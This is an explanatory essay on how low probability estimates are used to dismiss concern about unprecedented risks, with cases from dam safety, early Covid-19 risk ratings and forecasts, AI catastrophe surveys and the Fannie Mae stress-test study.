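# Low probability estimates used to dismiss concern about unprecedented risks

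## The argument from a low number

An unprecedented risk is a possible harm of a kind or scale that has not occurred before, so no direct record gives its frequency. People put probabilities on such harms anyway, and the probabilities often come out very small. Officials, companies and commentators have quoted small figures to answer worry about reactor accidents, mortgage securities, pandemics, particle colliders and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Some of that reassurance was sound and some of it failed badly. The speaker seldom spells out the argument behind it, which has three premises:

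1. The estimate concerns the event that people fear.
2. The estimate is reliable.
3. A probability this low is safe to set aside, given what is at stake.

If all three hold, concern is unwarranted.

In an invented example, a government builds a dam of a new design above a village of 2,000 people, and the villagers worry about it. At a public meeting, a district official tells them they have nothing to fear because engineers put the dam's yearly chance of failure at one in a million. If any of the argument's premises is false, the official's conclusion does not follow. The dam might still be safe, but the argument would have given the villagers no reason to worry less than they did before the meeting.

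### Where a figure like one in a million comes from

Nobody has watched the dam for a million years, so the engineers must have got their figure some other way.

The simplest way to estimate the probability that a dam will fail is to count past failures. In *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States*, Dupuis, de Melo and Rix (2023) counted 2,694 failures over about 5.6 million dam-years (one dam standing for one year), or roughly one failure per 2,100 dam-years. The rate varies a good deal with the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a probability. Timber dams failed about once in 260 dam-years, concrete dams about once in 2,800, and dams in their first five years about once in 550. The recorded rate is far higher for dams built after 1990 than for dams from the 1950s and 1960s, which Dupuis and colleagues attribute mostly to better record-keeping. They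 present all these rates as rough orders of magnitude and include every recorded failure, deadly or not. The villagers' dam is concrete, brand new and unlike any dam before it, so no table gives a failure rate for dams like it.

Engineers therefore break failure into steps. An event tree starts from a trigger and traces what could follow, while a fault tree starts from the failure and works back to its causes. Suppose the villagers' dam fails only if an extreme flood arrives (one chance in 1,000 in a given year), the main spillway gate then jams (one in 100) and the crew cannot open the spare gate in time (one in 10). The product of these chances is one in a million. But each factor has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. If the storm that brings the flood also cuts power to the gate and washes out the crew's road, the gate might jam one time in 10 and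 the crew might fail one time in two. The product is then one in 20,000.

Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, describes two safety valves that each fail with a probability of 1 in 500 per year. The probability that both fail together is 1 in 250,000 only if the failures are independent, and one careless maintenance crew could ruin both. Hansson also doubts that anyone can list every route to an accident in a complex system. On this view, fault trees are good for finding weak points but poor for estimating the overall probability of an accident.

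Statistical models fill some of the gaps by extending a pattern from common small events to rare large ones. Astronomers use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often giant ones occur. A hydrologist with eighty years of river levels might do the same for a flood that comes once in 1,000 years. The method works as long as the large events follow the pattern of the small ones.

Many of the remaining numbers are expert judgments. They come from elicitation, which means asking people or AI models for probabilities. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) describes how the US agency does this for its 360 dams and dikes. A team usually starts from even odds or a reference frequency, then moves the figure up or down as members list reasons why a step is more or less likely. The agency accepts errors of a factor of two or three because it uses the numbers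 to help allocate money and never as the sole basis for a decision. Hansson asks analysts to clearly distinguish such estimates from observed frequencies, which a villager who hears only "one in a million" cannot do.

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, and the organizers later grade the answers with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a score. The widely used Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If forecasts are well calibrated, it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. A superforecaster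 is a person with a tested record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term questions. The idea comes from two decades of research by Philip Tetlock. Prediction markets use money instead of scores. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if the event happens, and observers read its price as a probability.

These methods work poorly for probabilities as low as one in a million. If one forecaster gives the dam a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year and another gives it one in a thousand, their total Brier scores will differ by 0.00005 after fifty years without a failure, and a single question about rain would outweigh that difference. Checking calibration would take a very long record, because at one in a million per year, all 5.6 million American dam-years would have produced five or six failures. A fair price for the market contract would be a ten-thousandth of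 a cent. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that skill on everyday questions is weak evidence of skill on very rare events. The same difficulty applies to forecasts of AI disaster, including one reported by Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*, in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2030 at under 0.5 percent.

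### How each premise can fail at the dam

Hansson points out that a probability always refers to a specified event. Dam engineers use "failure" narrowly, to mean that the dam breaches and the reservoir escapes, but villagers may fear other events too. In February 2017 a spillway broke at Oroville Dam in California. The dam did not breach, yet more than 180,000 people had to leave their homes and reconstruction cost over $1 billion. An accurate estimate of the chance of a breach would have been little help to those people in judging their chance of having to evacuate. The Bureau of Reclamation now plans to assess such incidents as well, and expects them to be generally more likely than breaches because fewer things have to go wrong.

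The period an estimate covers also matters. A risk of one in a million per year is about one in 10,000 over a century, and a family that plans to stay for generations needs the figure for the century. A yearly figure for a mature dam in normal operation does not apply to the first years after filling, when American dams have failed most often.

Reliability is a particular worry with a new design. Teton Dam, a Bureau of Reclamation project, failed in 1976. Its designers had cut deep trenches into the foundation rock and packed them with soil, which left erodible fill directly against open cracks. Nobody had much experience with such trenches, but they looked like the cutoff trenches that the agency's engineers knew well, and the engineers did not immediately see a danger. An event tree drawn up at the time would probably have had no branch for this danger.

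Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the general problem as a formula. Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The engineers' one in a million is P(X | A), the chance of failure if their analysis is right. The villagers want P(X), the chance of failure whether or not the analysis is right. Suppose there is one chance in 100 that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and that a dam with such a mistake fails about as often as the average American dam, once in 2,000 years. The chance of failure is then about six in a million per year, and five of the six come from the possibility of a mistake. These inputs are only illustrative. The American average includes minor failures, which pushes the result up, but a very bad design could fail more often than average.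 Model uncertainty, the chance that the reasoning or model behind an estimate is wrong, can easily be the larger part of a very small risk.

Six in a million is still small, so the argument depends on the size of the harm. Expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. If a breach would kill all 2,000 villagers, a one-in-a-million chance per year means 0.002 expected deaths per year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces the use of "risk" to mean expected loss to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of nuclear plants.

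The Bureau of Reclamation uses the same idea in its guidelines. If a breach would kill up to ten people, the case for action strengthens once its yearly probability exceeds one in 10,000. For 100 deaths, the threshold drops to one in 100,000, which keeps the expected loss at 0.001 deaths per year. For 2,000 deaths, the same rule would give a threshold of one in two million, which the villagers' dam would exceed. But the agency stops lowering the threshold at one in a million, because otherwise very safe dams would compete for money with dams that are far more likely to fail. Below that probability, money does more good elsewhere, but the agency still wants extra scrutiny for any dam that could kill a great many people.

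Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states the underlying principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. One objection is that this would forbid almost everything, since somebody can always imagine a large enough disaster. Price thinks the objection is reasonable and replies that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm.

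Expected loss also leaves out differences between risks that can matter. One chance in 1,000 of killing 1,000 people has the same expected loss as one chance in 10 of killing ten people, but Hansson notes that there can be moral reasons to treat them differently. It can matter too who bears the risk. If the dam's electricity goes to a distant city, the villagers bear the danger while people in the city benefit.

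The official might correctly add that the villagers accept far greater dangers every day. The average American's chance of dying from any cause in a given year is about 0.9 percent, some 9,000 times the figure for the dam. But Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, lists the inference from "smaller than a risk you accept" to "acceptable" as the sheer size fallacy. The villagers accept the risk of driving to market because they want to go there, and that doesn't commit them to accepting the risk from the dam.

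A campaigner who frightens the village with a high number relies on the same premises. The number has to concern the right event and rest on sound reasoning, and the campaigner has to explain what follows from it.

### From the engineers to the villagers

The official did not calculate the figure. It passed from an engineering team to a ministry, then to the official and then to the meeting, and its meaning can change on the way even if everybody is honest. The engineers may have written that one in a million was their best estimate for a breach in normal operation and that they had low confidence in it. At the Bureau of Reclamation, low confidence means that new information could change the estimate enough to matter for the decision. A civil servant then passes on only the best estimate. The official adds "so you have nothing to fear", which is a judgment about the stakes that no engineer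 made. Most of the villagers take this to mean that they are safe. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, people need a lot of quantitative training to do anything with such a number except file it under "insignificantly small".

The people who speak for a technology sometimes give a lower estimate of its risk than the people who work on it. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He remarked that at management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

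### Dismissal and the legitimate uses of a low number

Dismissal means using a low probability to end discussion of a risk, as the official at the meeting does. The same one-in-a-million estimate also has good uses.

One use of a low estimate is to rank repairs. An agency with hundreds of dams cannot repair them all at once, and a dam with a one in a million chance of failure should normally wait behind one with a chance of one in 10,000. But the Bureau of Reclamation does not treat an estimate below its guideline as enough to justify inaction. The team must also make a written case that the estimate is consistent with the dam's design, condition and behavior. Monitoring continues, and the team can still recommend cheap improvements however low the estimate is.

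A low number can also calm a baseless fear. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might convert all the natural water on Earth into polywater and end life. Polywater turned out not to exist, and Hansson observes that scientists might never have found that out if they had heeded the warning and stopped their experiments. Hansson suggests asking of any vague danger whether it comes more from acting than from not acting, whether the thing is new, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it disturbs a complex system in balance, such as an ecosystem. By these criteria, there is fairly good reason to take the villagers' fear seriously, because the design is new and only building the dam creates the danger, although the harm would stay within one valley. There is much less reason to take seriously a rumor that the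 reservoir will set off an earthquake on another continent, and the official could justifiably dismiss it.

Confidence in an estimate also affects what to study next. When confidence is low, the Bureau of Reclamation tries to increase it before paying for major works, for example by drilling into the foundation or updating the flood estimates. If a dam of a new design is given a one-in-a-million chance of failure with low confidence, that is a good reason to investigate further.

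In practice, these uses can amount to dismissal. A dam that ranks last every year for thirty years gets no repairs, and the people below it may fairly ask how that differs from neglect. Speakers also mix ranking with dismissal. Price criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Part of that is ranking, since attention is scarce, but the editors also called the worry "fearmongering", which goes well beyond giving it a lower priority.

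The official's motives are also hard to judge, because someone who wants to stop a panic and someone who wants to end the meeting early would say the same thing. What happens after the meeting is better evidence. If engineers keep inspecting the dam, and a crack or a wet patch on its downstream face would reopen the question, the official was ranking the risk or calming a fear. If nobody is assigned to check again, the official used the number to end the discussion.

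## When the number answers a different question

The first premise of the argument from a low number is that the estimate concerns the event people fear. Even an accurate estimate may cover only the next few weeks when people are worried about the next few years, count only the largest version of a disaster, or apply only if something else happens first. All three problems occurred during the Covid-19 pandemic, and they are occurring again with forecasts of harm from AI.

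### "Low at this time"

By January 20, 2020, China had confirmed about 200 infections and three deaths from a new coronavirus. That day the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) updated its public page on the outbreak. CDC's *2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV), Wuhan, China* (2020) said the "immediate health risk" to the general American public was "deemed to be low at this time". Eight days later, when there were five American patients, CDC (2020) again described the immediate risk as "believed to be low at this time".

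The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's disease agency, used similar words for longer. Its *Outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2)*, dated February 14, 2020, described the risk for the population of the EU, its close partners and the UK as "currently low". The agency had counted 44 cases in the region and could trace all of them to known clusters. It judged widespread infection unlikely during the peak of that winter's flu season, which it expected to last several more weeks.

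These ratings were about right for the period they covered. Someone in Ohio or Lyon had very little chance of catching the virus in mid-February. But a hospital manager deciding whether to order masks for April needed an estimate for April, which "currently low" did not provide. The same ECDC document contained much of what the manager needed: the virus spread well enough to sustain itself in a community, each infected person passed it to two or three others, more imported cases were fairly likely, and sustained transmission would have a moderate to high impact.

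ECDC's low ratings also depended on cases being detected early and infection being properly controlled. In *Outbreak of acute respiratory syndrome associated with a novel coronavirus, Wuhan, China* (2020), from January 22, ECDC considered a detected case unlikely to infect others in Europe, but it rated the risk of community spread as very high if a case was found late and proper precautions weren't taken. Nine days later, *Outbreak of acute respiratory syndrome associated with a novel coronavirus, China* (2020) rated the likelihood of further spread as "very low to low if cases are detected early" and hospitals control infection properly. By mid-February, ECDC was warning that mild cases could easily go unnoticed because they looked like flu, which was a good reason to doubt that cases would be detected early.

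Neither agency used the word "low" to end discussion. CDC announced precautions in the same paragraph, and ECDC told health authorities to review their pandemic plans. ECDC does seem to have been too confident when it called ongoing community transmission "very unlikely." Its reason was that every known case had a known source, but few places could test widely at the time. That doubt is about the estimate's reliability, though, and would remain even if everyone had understood which weeks the estimate covered.

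### A worst case of 200 deaths

The British government's classified risk assessments gave each type of emergency a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a challenging but plausible version for officials to prepare for. In the 2019 edition, the scenario for an emerging infectious disease had 200 people dying and 2,000 falling ill, while the one for pandemic influenza had 820,000 dying and half the population falling ill. These planning figures describe the size of the harm, not its probability, but a small one can reassure people in much the same way as a low probability.

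The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) explains where the 200 came from. Officials based the scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, so it described a disease that does not spread well enough to cause a pandemic. They also assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The influenza figure left out countermeasures because nobody could predict how well they would work. Anyone who compared 200 with 820,000 was therefore comparing a contained outbreak with an uncontained one.

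The probabilities had a similar gap. A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3 percent in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. No scenario covered a pandemic of anything else. The disease scenario was based on 2013 advice from an expert committee, which had called such an outbreak likely but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further.

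By the end of 2023 the UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. The government's guidance said these scenarios were not predictions, so it would be unfair to treat the 200 as a failed prediction of that toll. The Inquiry objected to how the figure shaped preparations. Officials assumed they did not need to prepare separately for a pandemic of a new disease other than flu, and the Inquiry called the lack of such a scenario a "fundamental error". There may have been no plan even for the smaller outbreak. Successive risk assessments had referred to a national contingency plan for SARS, but the government could not produce one, and the Inquiry was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

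### Two figures from March 2020

By the middle of March 2020 many countries were closing schools and businesses, and some commentators thought this was an overreaction. Ioannidis (2020), a professor of medicine and epidemiology at Stanford, argued in *A fiasco in the making*, an essay for the medical news site STAT, that governments were making huge decisions without reliable data. He thought the share of infected people who die could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1 percent. In a passage that became famous and was later reprinted by the medical blog Science-Based Medicine, he took 0.3 percent as a mid-range guess and supposed that 1 percent of Americans, about 3.3 million people, would catch the virus. That gives about 10,000 deaths, few enough to go unnoticed within the usual uncertainty about deaths from flu-like illness.

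The estimate of 10,000 deaths depends heavily on the assumption that 1 percent of Americans would be infected. With the same fatality rate and 40 percent infected, the estimate is about 400,000. The calculation doesn't estimate how likely infections were to stop at 1 percent, which was what people most needed to know. On the day the essay came out, *Stanford prof* (2020), a post on the conservative news blog Hot Air, repeated the calculation under a headline suggesting that the virus was "too mild to justify these aggressive countermeasures".

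Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair* defended the essay by pointing out that Ioannidis had also allowed for deaths on the scale of the 1918 flu. The editors later attached a correction listing errors and omissions in the defense, but this point about the essay is fair, and it counts against the people who quoted only the 10,000 figure. In April, however, Ioannidis did make an estimate. Based on limited testing data, he put American deaths that season at fewer than 40,000, which was much too low.

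Richard Epstein, a law professor at New York University, had published a lower figure on March 16 in an essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. Ricochet's reprint, *Coronavirus Isn't a Pandemic* (2020), preserves the original wording. Epstein expected deaths worldwide to rise about eightfold, to just under 50,000, and applied roughly the same multiplier to the 67 American deaths so far, which gave "about 500 deaths at the end". He was optimistic because he thought that people would change their behavior, that the danger to the old was a poor guide to how the virus would spread among everyone else, and that the virus would weaken over time, partly because of warmer weather.

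Using one multiplier for every country makes sense only if their epidemics are equally advanced. Epstein's own figures gave reason to doubt that they were. Italy already had 24,747 cases and 1,809 deaths, a month after ECDC had counted 44 cases in its whole region.

Conservatives close to President Trump and numerous administration officials were circulating the essay, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Reason's *Richard Epstein Cops to a 'Stupid Gaffe' in Controversial Coronavirus Essay*. The American death toll passed 500 within about a week. Epstein told Reason that the 500 figure had been "a stupid gaffe" and should have been 5,000. A later version of the essay, published by the Hoover Institution (2020), opens with a full retraction, in which he calls the numbers the largest "unforced intellectual error" of his academic career.

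Epstein did not retract the argument. In the new introduction, Epstein wrote that 9,655 Americans had died by April 6, far fewer than the million or more that standard models predicted. The death count was accurate, but Epstein repeated the earlier mistake about time by comparing it with predictions for the whole epidemic, which was only a few weeks old in the United States.

The estimates of 500 and 10,000 failed for different reasons. Epstein forecast the total number of American deaths, which was what people feared, and he was wrong. His forecast satisfied the first premise of the argument from a low number but failed the second. Ioannidis calculated his 10,000 correctly, but for a situation that never occurred.

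Higher forecasts were available at the time. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of experts taken on March 16, the day Epstein's essay appeared. The experts gave a 45 percent chance of more than 250,000 American deaths by the end of 2020. Their 90 percent prediction interval started at 6,000, twelve times Epstein's figure. The recorded toll by year's end was 336,802. The experts' central estimate was also too low, but they had treated a toll of that size as a serious possibility.

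### Fifty deaths or a tenth of humanity

Changing the event being forecast can change a probability even more than changing the date. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a series of surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute runs with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the main results.

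On one question, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. The experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

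Another question concerned an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die before it ends. The median expert put the probability of this at 1 percent by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. By 2100 the figures rise to 2 and 10 percent. A speaker could therefore truthfully report from this one survey either that experts consider a major AI disaster more likely than not by 2050, or that they put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 1 percent. The second claim needs the condition "if progress is slow", and both need a description of the event.

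A tenth of humanity is now more than 800 million people. Covid-19 killed far fewer. The 1918 flu would not have counted either, since by the figures in Epstein's essay it killed between 50 and 100 million of the world's nearly two billion people. The organizers of a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity used the same threshold for catastrophe. It is sensible for studying threats to civilization, but it would exclude an AI-assisted attack that killed ten million people in 2040, so someone who fears such an attack learns little from the 1 percent.

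A very broad definition causes the opposite problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts answered the same questions over several rounds. They judged 24 kinds of AI risk, including cyberattacks, loss of privacy and growing inequality. They gave 18 of them a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organizations and governments take no new measures. Even with practical, cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

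MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public guide to the study, defines a catastrophe as any one of several outcomes, including more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, and intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms.

| Survey | Event | By | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 62% |
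| Same | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | Slow / rapid AI progress | 0.08% / 1% |
| Same | Same | 2050 | Slow / rapid AI progress | 1% / 5% |
| Same | Same | 2100 | Slow / rapid AI progress | 2% / 10% |
| MIT | A million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or civilization-scale intangible harm | 2030 | No new measures | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

The dollar threshold is much easier to reach than the others. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion in one country, although AI is involved in only part of it. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that one member of the Delphi panel called the question "severely flawed" for a related reason. If 200 graphic designers who earned $50,000 each lose a year's work to AI,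 the damage exceeds $1 million, even if the rest of society benefits. By the same reasoning, two million such workers would lose $100 billion. The definition seems to allow counting job losses this way, but it is unclear how many panelists did.

In its announcement, the University of Queensland (2026) quoted a warning of "at least a 10 per cent chance of more than one million deaths", followed by the financial and political alternatives. The warning is accurate as the chance that at least one of these outcomes occurs. A listener who remembers it as a one-in-ten chance of a million deaths has been alarmed by a figure for something else, just as a listener who hears only LEAP's 1 percent has been reassured by one. The two surveys barely conflict, because LEAP's experts could think a tenth of humanity is very unlikely to die by 2030 and also agree with every answer from the Delphi panel.

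### If AI progress is slow

LEAP's catastrophe figures are conditional forecasts, meaning each one assumes a particular scenario for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher in the rapid scenario, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the estimate is 0.08 percent in the slow scenario and 1 percent in the rapid one, more than twelve times higher.

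Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

To get an overall probability of catastrophe, one has to weight the two forecasts by the chance of each scenario. Leaving out anything in between,

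P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | slow) × P(slow) + P(catastrophe | rapid) × P(rapid)

For 2050, someone who considers the two scenarios equally likely gets 3 percent, and someone who is 90 percent sure of rapid progress gets 4.6 percent. Anyone who gives the 1 percent as the risk from AI is assuming that progress will certainly be slow, and most listeners would want an argument for that assumption.

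Sometimes a forecast's condition has already come true. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters on how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent for 2028, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If those yearly rates held for a decade, the total risk would be about 3 percent and 14 percent, respectively.

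Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team in April 2025. Most of the people who gave the 0.3 percent estimate therefore believed AI was years away from something it could already do.

It would be premature to replace 0.3 percent with 1.5 percent, however, because a model that does well on a written test may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site tested this in a randomized trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from the summer of 2025, a few with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters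 and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6 percent of the internet-only group completed all three core tasks, against 5.2 percent of those with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Forecasters had expected 12 and 27 percent, respectively.

After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. This survey also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. In this case, the lower figure was better supported than the higher one, and anyone who used the crossed threshold to argue that the risk had jumped fivefold would have overstated what was known.

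The trial offers only limited reassurance because it tested novices with models from one summer. The forecasters said their median estimate would rise to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 5 percent of the others. If half of the AI group succeeded, their estimate would be 1.3 percent.

An estimate can also assume that safeguards are in place. In the earlier study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. An official who quotes the 0.4 percent to calm people should be able to show that both measures are in place.

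### What a precise question has to leave out

Forecasters can reasonably reply to complaints about narrow questions that nobody can grade a forecast unless the question specifies a date, a threshold and which cases count, and that each of these choices excludes something somebody cares about.

In LEAP's ninth wave, experts gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, though many people would say that a major government had restricted an AI model. The institute was right to stick to its wording, since changing a question's terms after the fact would make it useless as a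 test of foresight.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the British government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, made a similar defense to the Covid-19 Inquiry. Hammond said it was not reasonable to plan for everything that could happen, and that the secretariat lacked the capacity for many pandemic scenarios. The Inquiry agreed that no government can foresee everything, and it considered both existing scenarios rational. But SARS and the related disease MERS had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, even a pandemic, so this omission was hard to excuse. The government's 2022 assessment used more general disease scenarios, and the government says it has since opened the process to more outside challenge.

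The reply justifies writing narrow questions with sensible boundaries, but not using the answer to a narrow question to settle a broader one. Making every question as broad as possible wouldn't help either, because a probability that covers both a million deaths and a large financial loss is hard to act on. Asking about several thresholds, dates and scenarios, as LEAP did, works better because listeners can look for the combination closest to the one they are worried about. Sometimes they won't find a close match, as with an AI disaster that kills a million people, for which LEAP's published highlights have no figure.

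## When the model behind the number is wrong

An estimate can address the exact event people fear and still rest on faulty reasoning. In 2002 three economists examined the risk that American taxpayers would have to rescue Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, and called it "effectively zero". The government took over both companies in 2008.

### One in 500,000

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders. They hold some of the loans and bundle others into securities, guaranteeing the payments to investors. In 1992 private shareholders owned both companies, but Congress had chartered them, and many investors assumed that the government would cover their debts in a crisis. That year Congress created a regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to work out how much capital the companies needed to absorb losses.

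OFHEO responded with a stress test, which took effect in 2002. The agency assumed ten bad years in which interest rates rose or fell by up to six percentage points and stayed there. It also assumed that borrowers nationwide would default roughly as badly as those who had taken out loans in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, the worst regional record it could find. Each company had to hold enough capital to survive the decade, plus another 30 percent.

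*Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard* (Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag, 2002), a study commissioned by Fannie Mae, estimated how likely such a decade was. Joseph Stiglitz had won the Nobel prize in economics the year before. The authors assumed that the government would stand behind all the companies' debt, that OFHEO would enforce its rule effectively and that both companies would hold enough capital to pass the test. Under these assumptions, a company could become insolvent only in a shock at least as severe as the one in the test, so the chance of insolvency had to be lower than the chance of such a shock.

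To estimate the chance of the shock, they fitted a statistical model to monthly yields on US government debt from December 1958 to September 2000 and used it to generate three million possible futures. They wisely drew the surprises in those futures from the errors their model had made on past data, whereas many financial models assume that surprises follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Within those 42 years of data, the ten-year yield had once fallen by 1.76 percentage points in a month, almost six standard deviations (the usual measure of spread around an average). Under a normal distribution, a fall that large would happen about once in 40 million years.

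When the authors started from the conditions of 2000, only 65 of the three million simulated futures contained a large enough fall in interest rates, and none contained a large enough rise. When they started from all past conditions instead, the fall occurred and lasted the full decade in 29,709 futures, about 1 percent. But the test also prescribed how short-term and long-term rates should relate for the last nine years, and no future met that condition. The authors concluded that the chance of the test scenario was below one in 500,000 and might be smaller than one in three million. At those odds, the expected cost to the government would be under $2 million, even if the scenario caused it to lose all of the $1 trillion in guaranteed debt.

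The figure dropped from 1 percent to zero when the authors required a particular pattern of rates. They counted a future only if every rate stayed within 10 percent of its prescribed value, which excluded decades that followed a different pattern but did just as much damage. They also found no future that combined the initial rate shock with the assumed loan losses. But they had fewer than twenty annual figures for loan losses, starting in 1983, all from years when national losses were less than a fifth of the assumed rate.

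Stiglitz and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits. They wrote that very rare events are hard to analyze accurately, that weak enforcement would make their estimate too low, and that any model may omit or misdescribe something important. They called one in 500,000 an upper bound rather than their best prediction. But they judged that none of this changed the basic conclusion, and that even a tenfold error would leave the expected cost "very modest".

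They also considered another Great Depression. In the early 1990s, the White House budget office had tested the companies against ten years of Depression conditions and found that both would survive. A similar test by the Department of Housing and Urban Development had a worse result. According to the Hudson Institute, the department assumed that house prices would fall by 10 percent a year for four years and found that Fannie Mae would last between seven and eight of the ten years.

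Fannie Mae published the study with a foreword in which its head of regulatory policy repeated both probabilities and the words "effectively zero". In February 2004 the company's chief executive, Franklin Raines, told a Senate committee about "the comfort policymakers should take" from the study (*Statement of Franklin D. Raines*, 2004). He said that the finding depended on Fannie Mae holding enough capital to pass the stress test. Later in the statement he argued that a new regulator did not need the power, which bank regulators had, to raise the company's minimum capital, though he was willing to give the regulator complete freedom to adjust the stress test.

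### A test the companies kept passing

Both companies reported more capital than the test required in every one of the 24 quarters it was in force. On September 6, 2008, the government declared them insolvent and took control. The Treasury put in $187.5 billion. The companies later paid the Treasury more than that in dividends, but taxpayers had taken on an enormous risk that the study had valued at no more than a few million dollars. Some officials had seen the danger earlier. In a draft paper for Brookings (2018), participants in the rescue recall that the two companies were at the top of their policy priorities from July 2006.

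The companies failed even though the full stress scenario never occurred. One in 500,000 may have been a fair estimate of how often that scenario occurs. The mistake was to assume that nothing milder could bankrupt a company that passed the test.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructed the part of OFHEO's model that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated the estimates. The model predicted too few defaults even when given the actual path of house prices and interest rates, which OFHEO could not have known in advance. About 2 percent of the loans defaulted within two years of the end of 2007, compared with a prediction of about 0.5 percent.

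Borrowers' behavior had changed. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90 percent of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60 percent. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were 16 times as likely. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model every quarter, using only data available at the time, its errors during the housing bust fell by about half. Adding credit scores, loan documentation, local unemployment and local house prices improved the model further.

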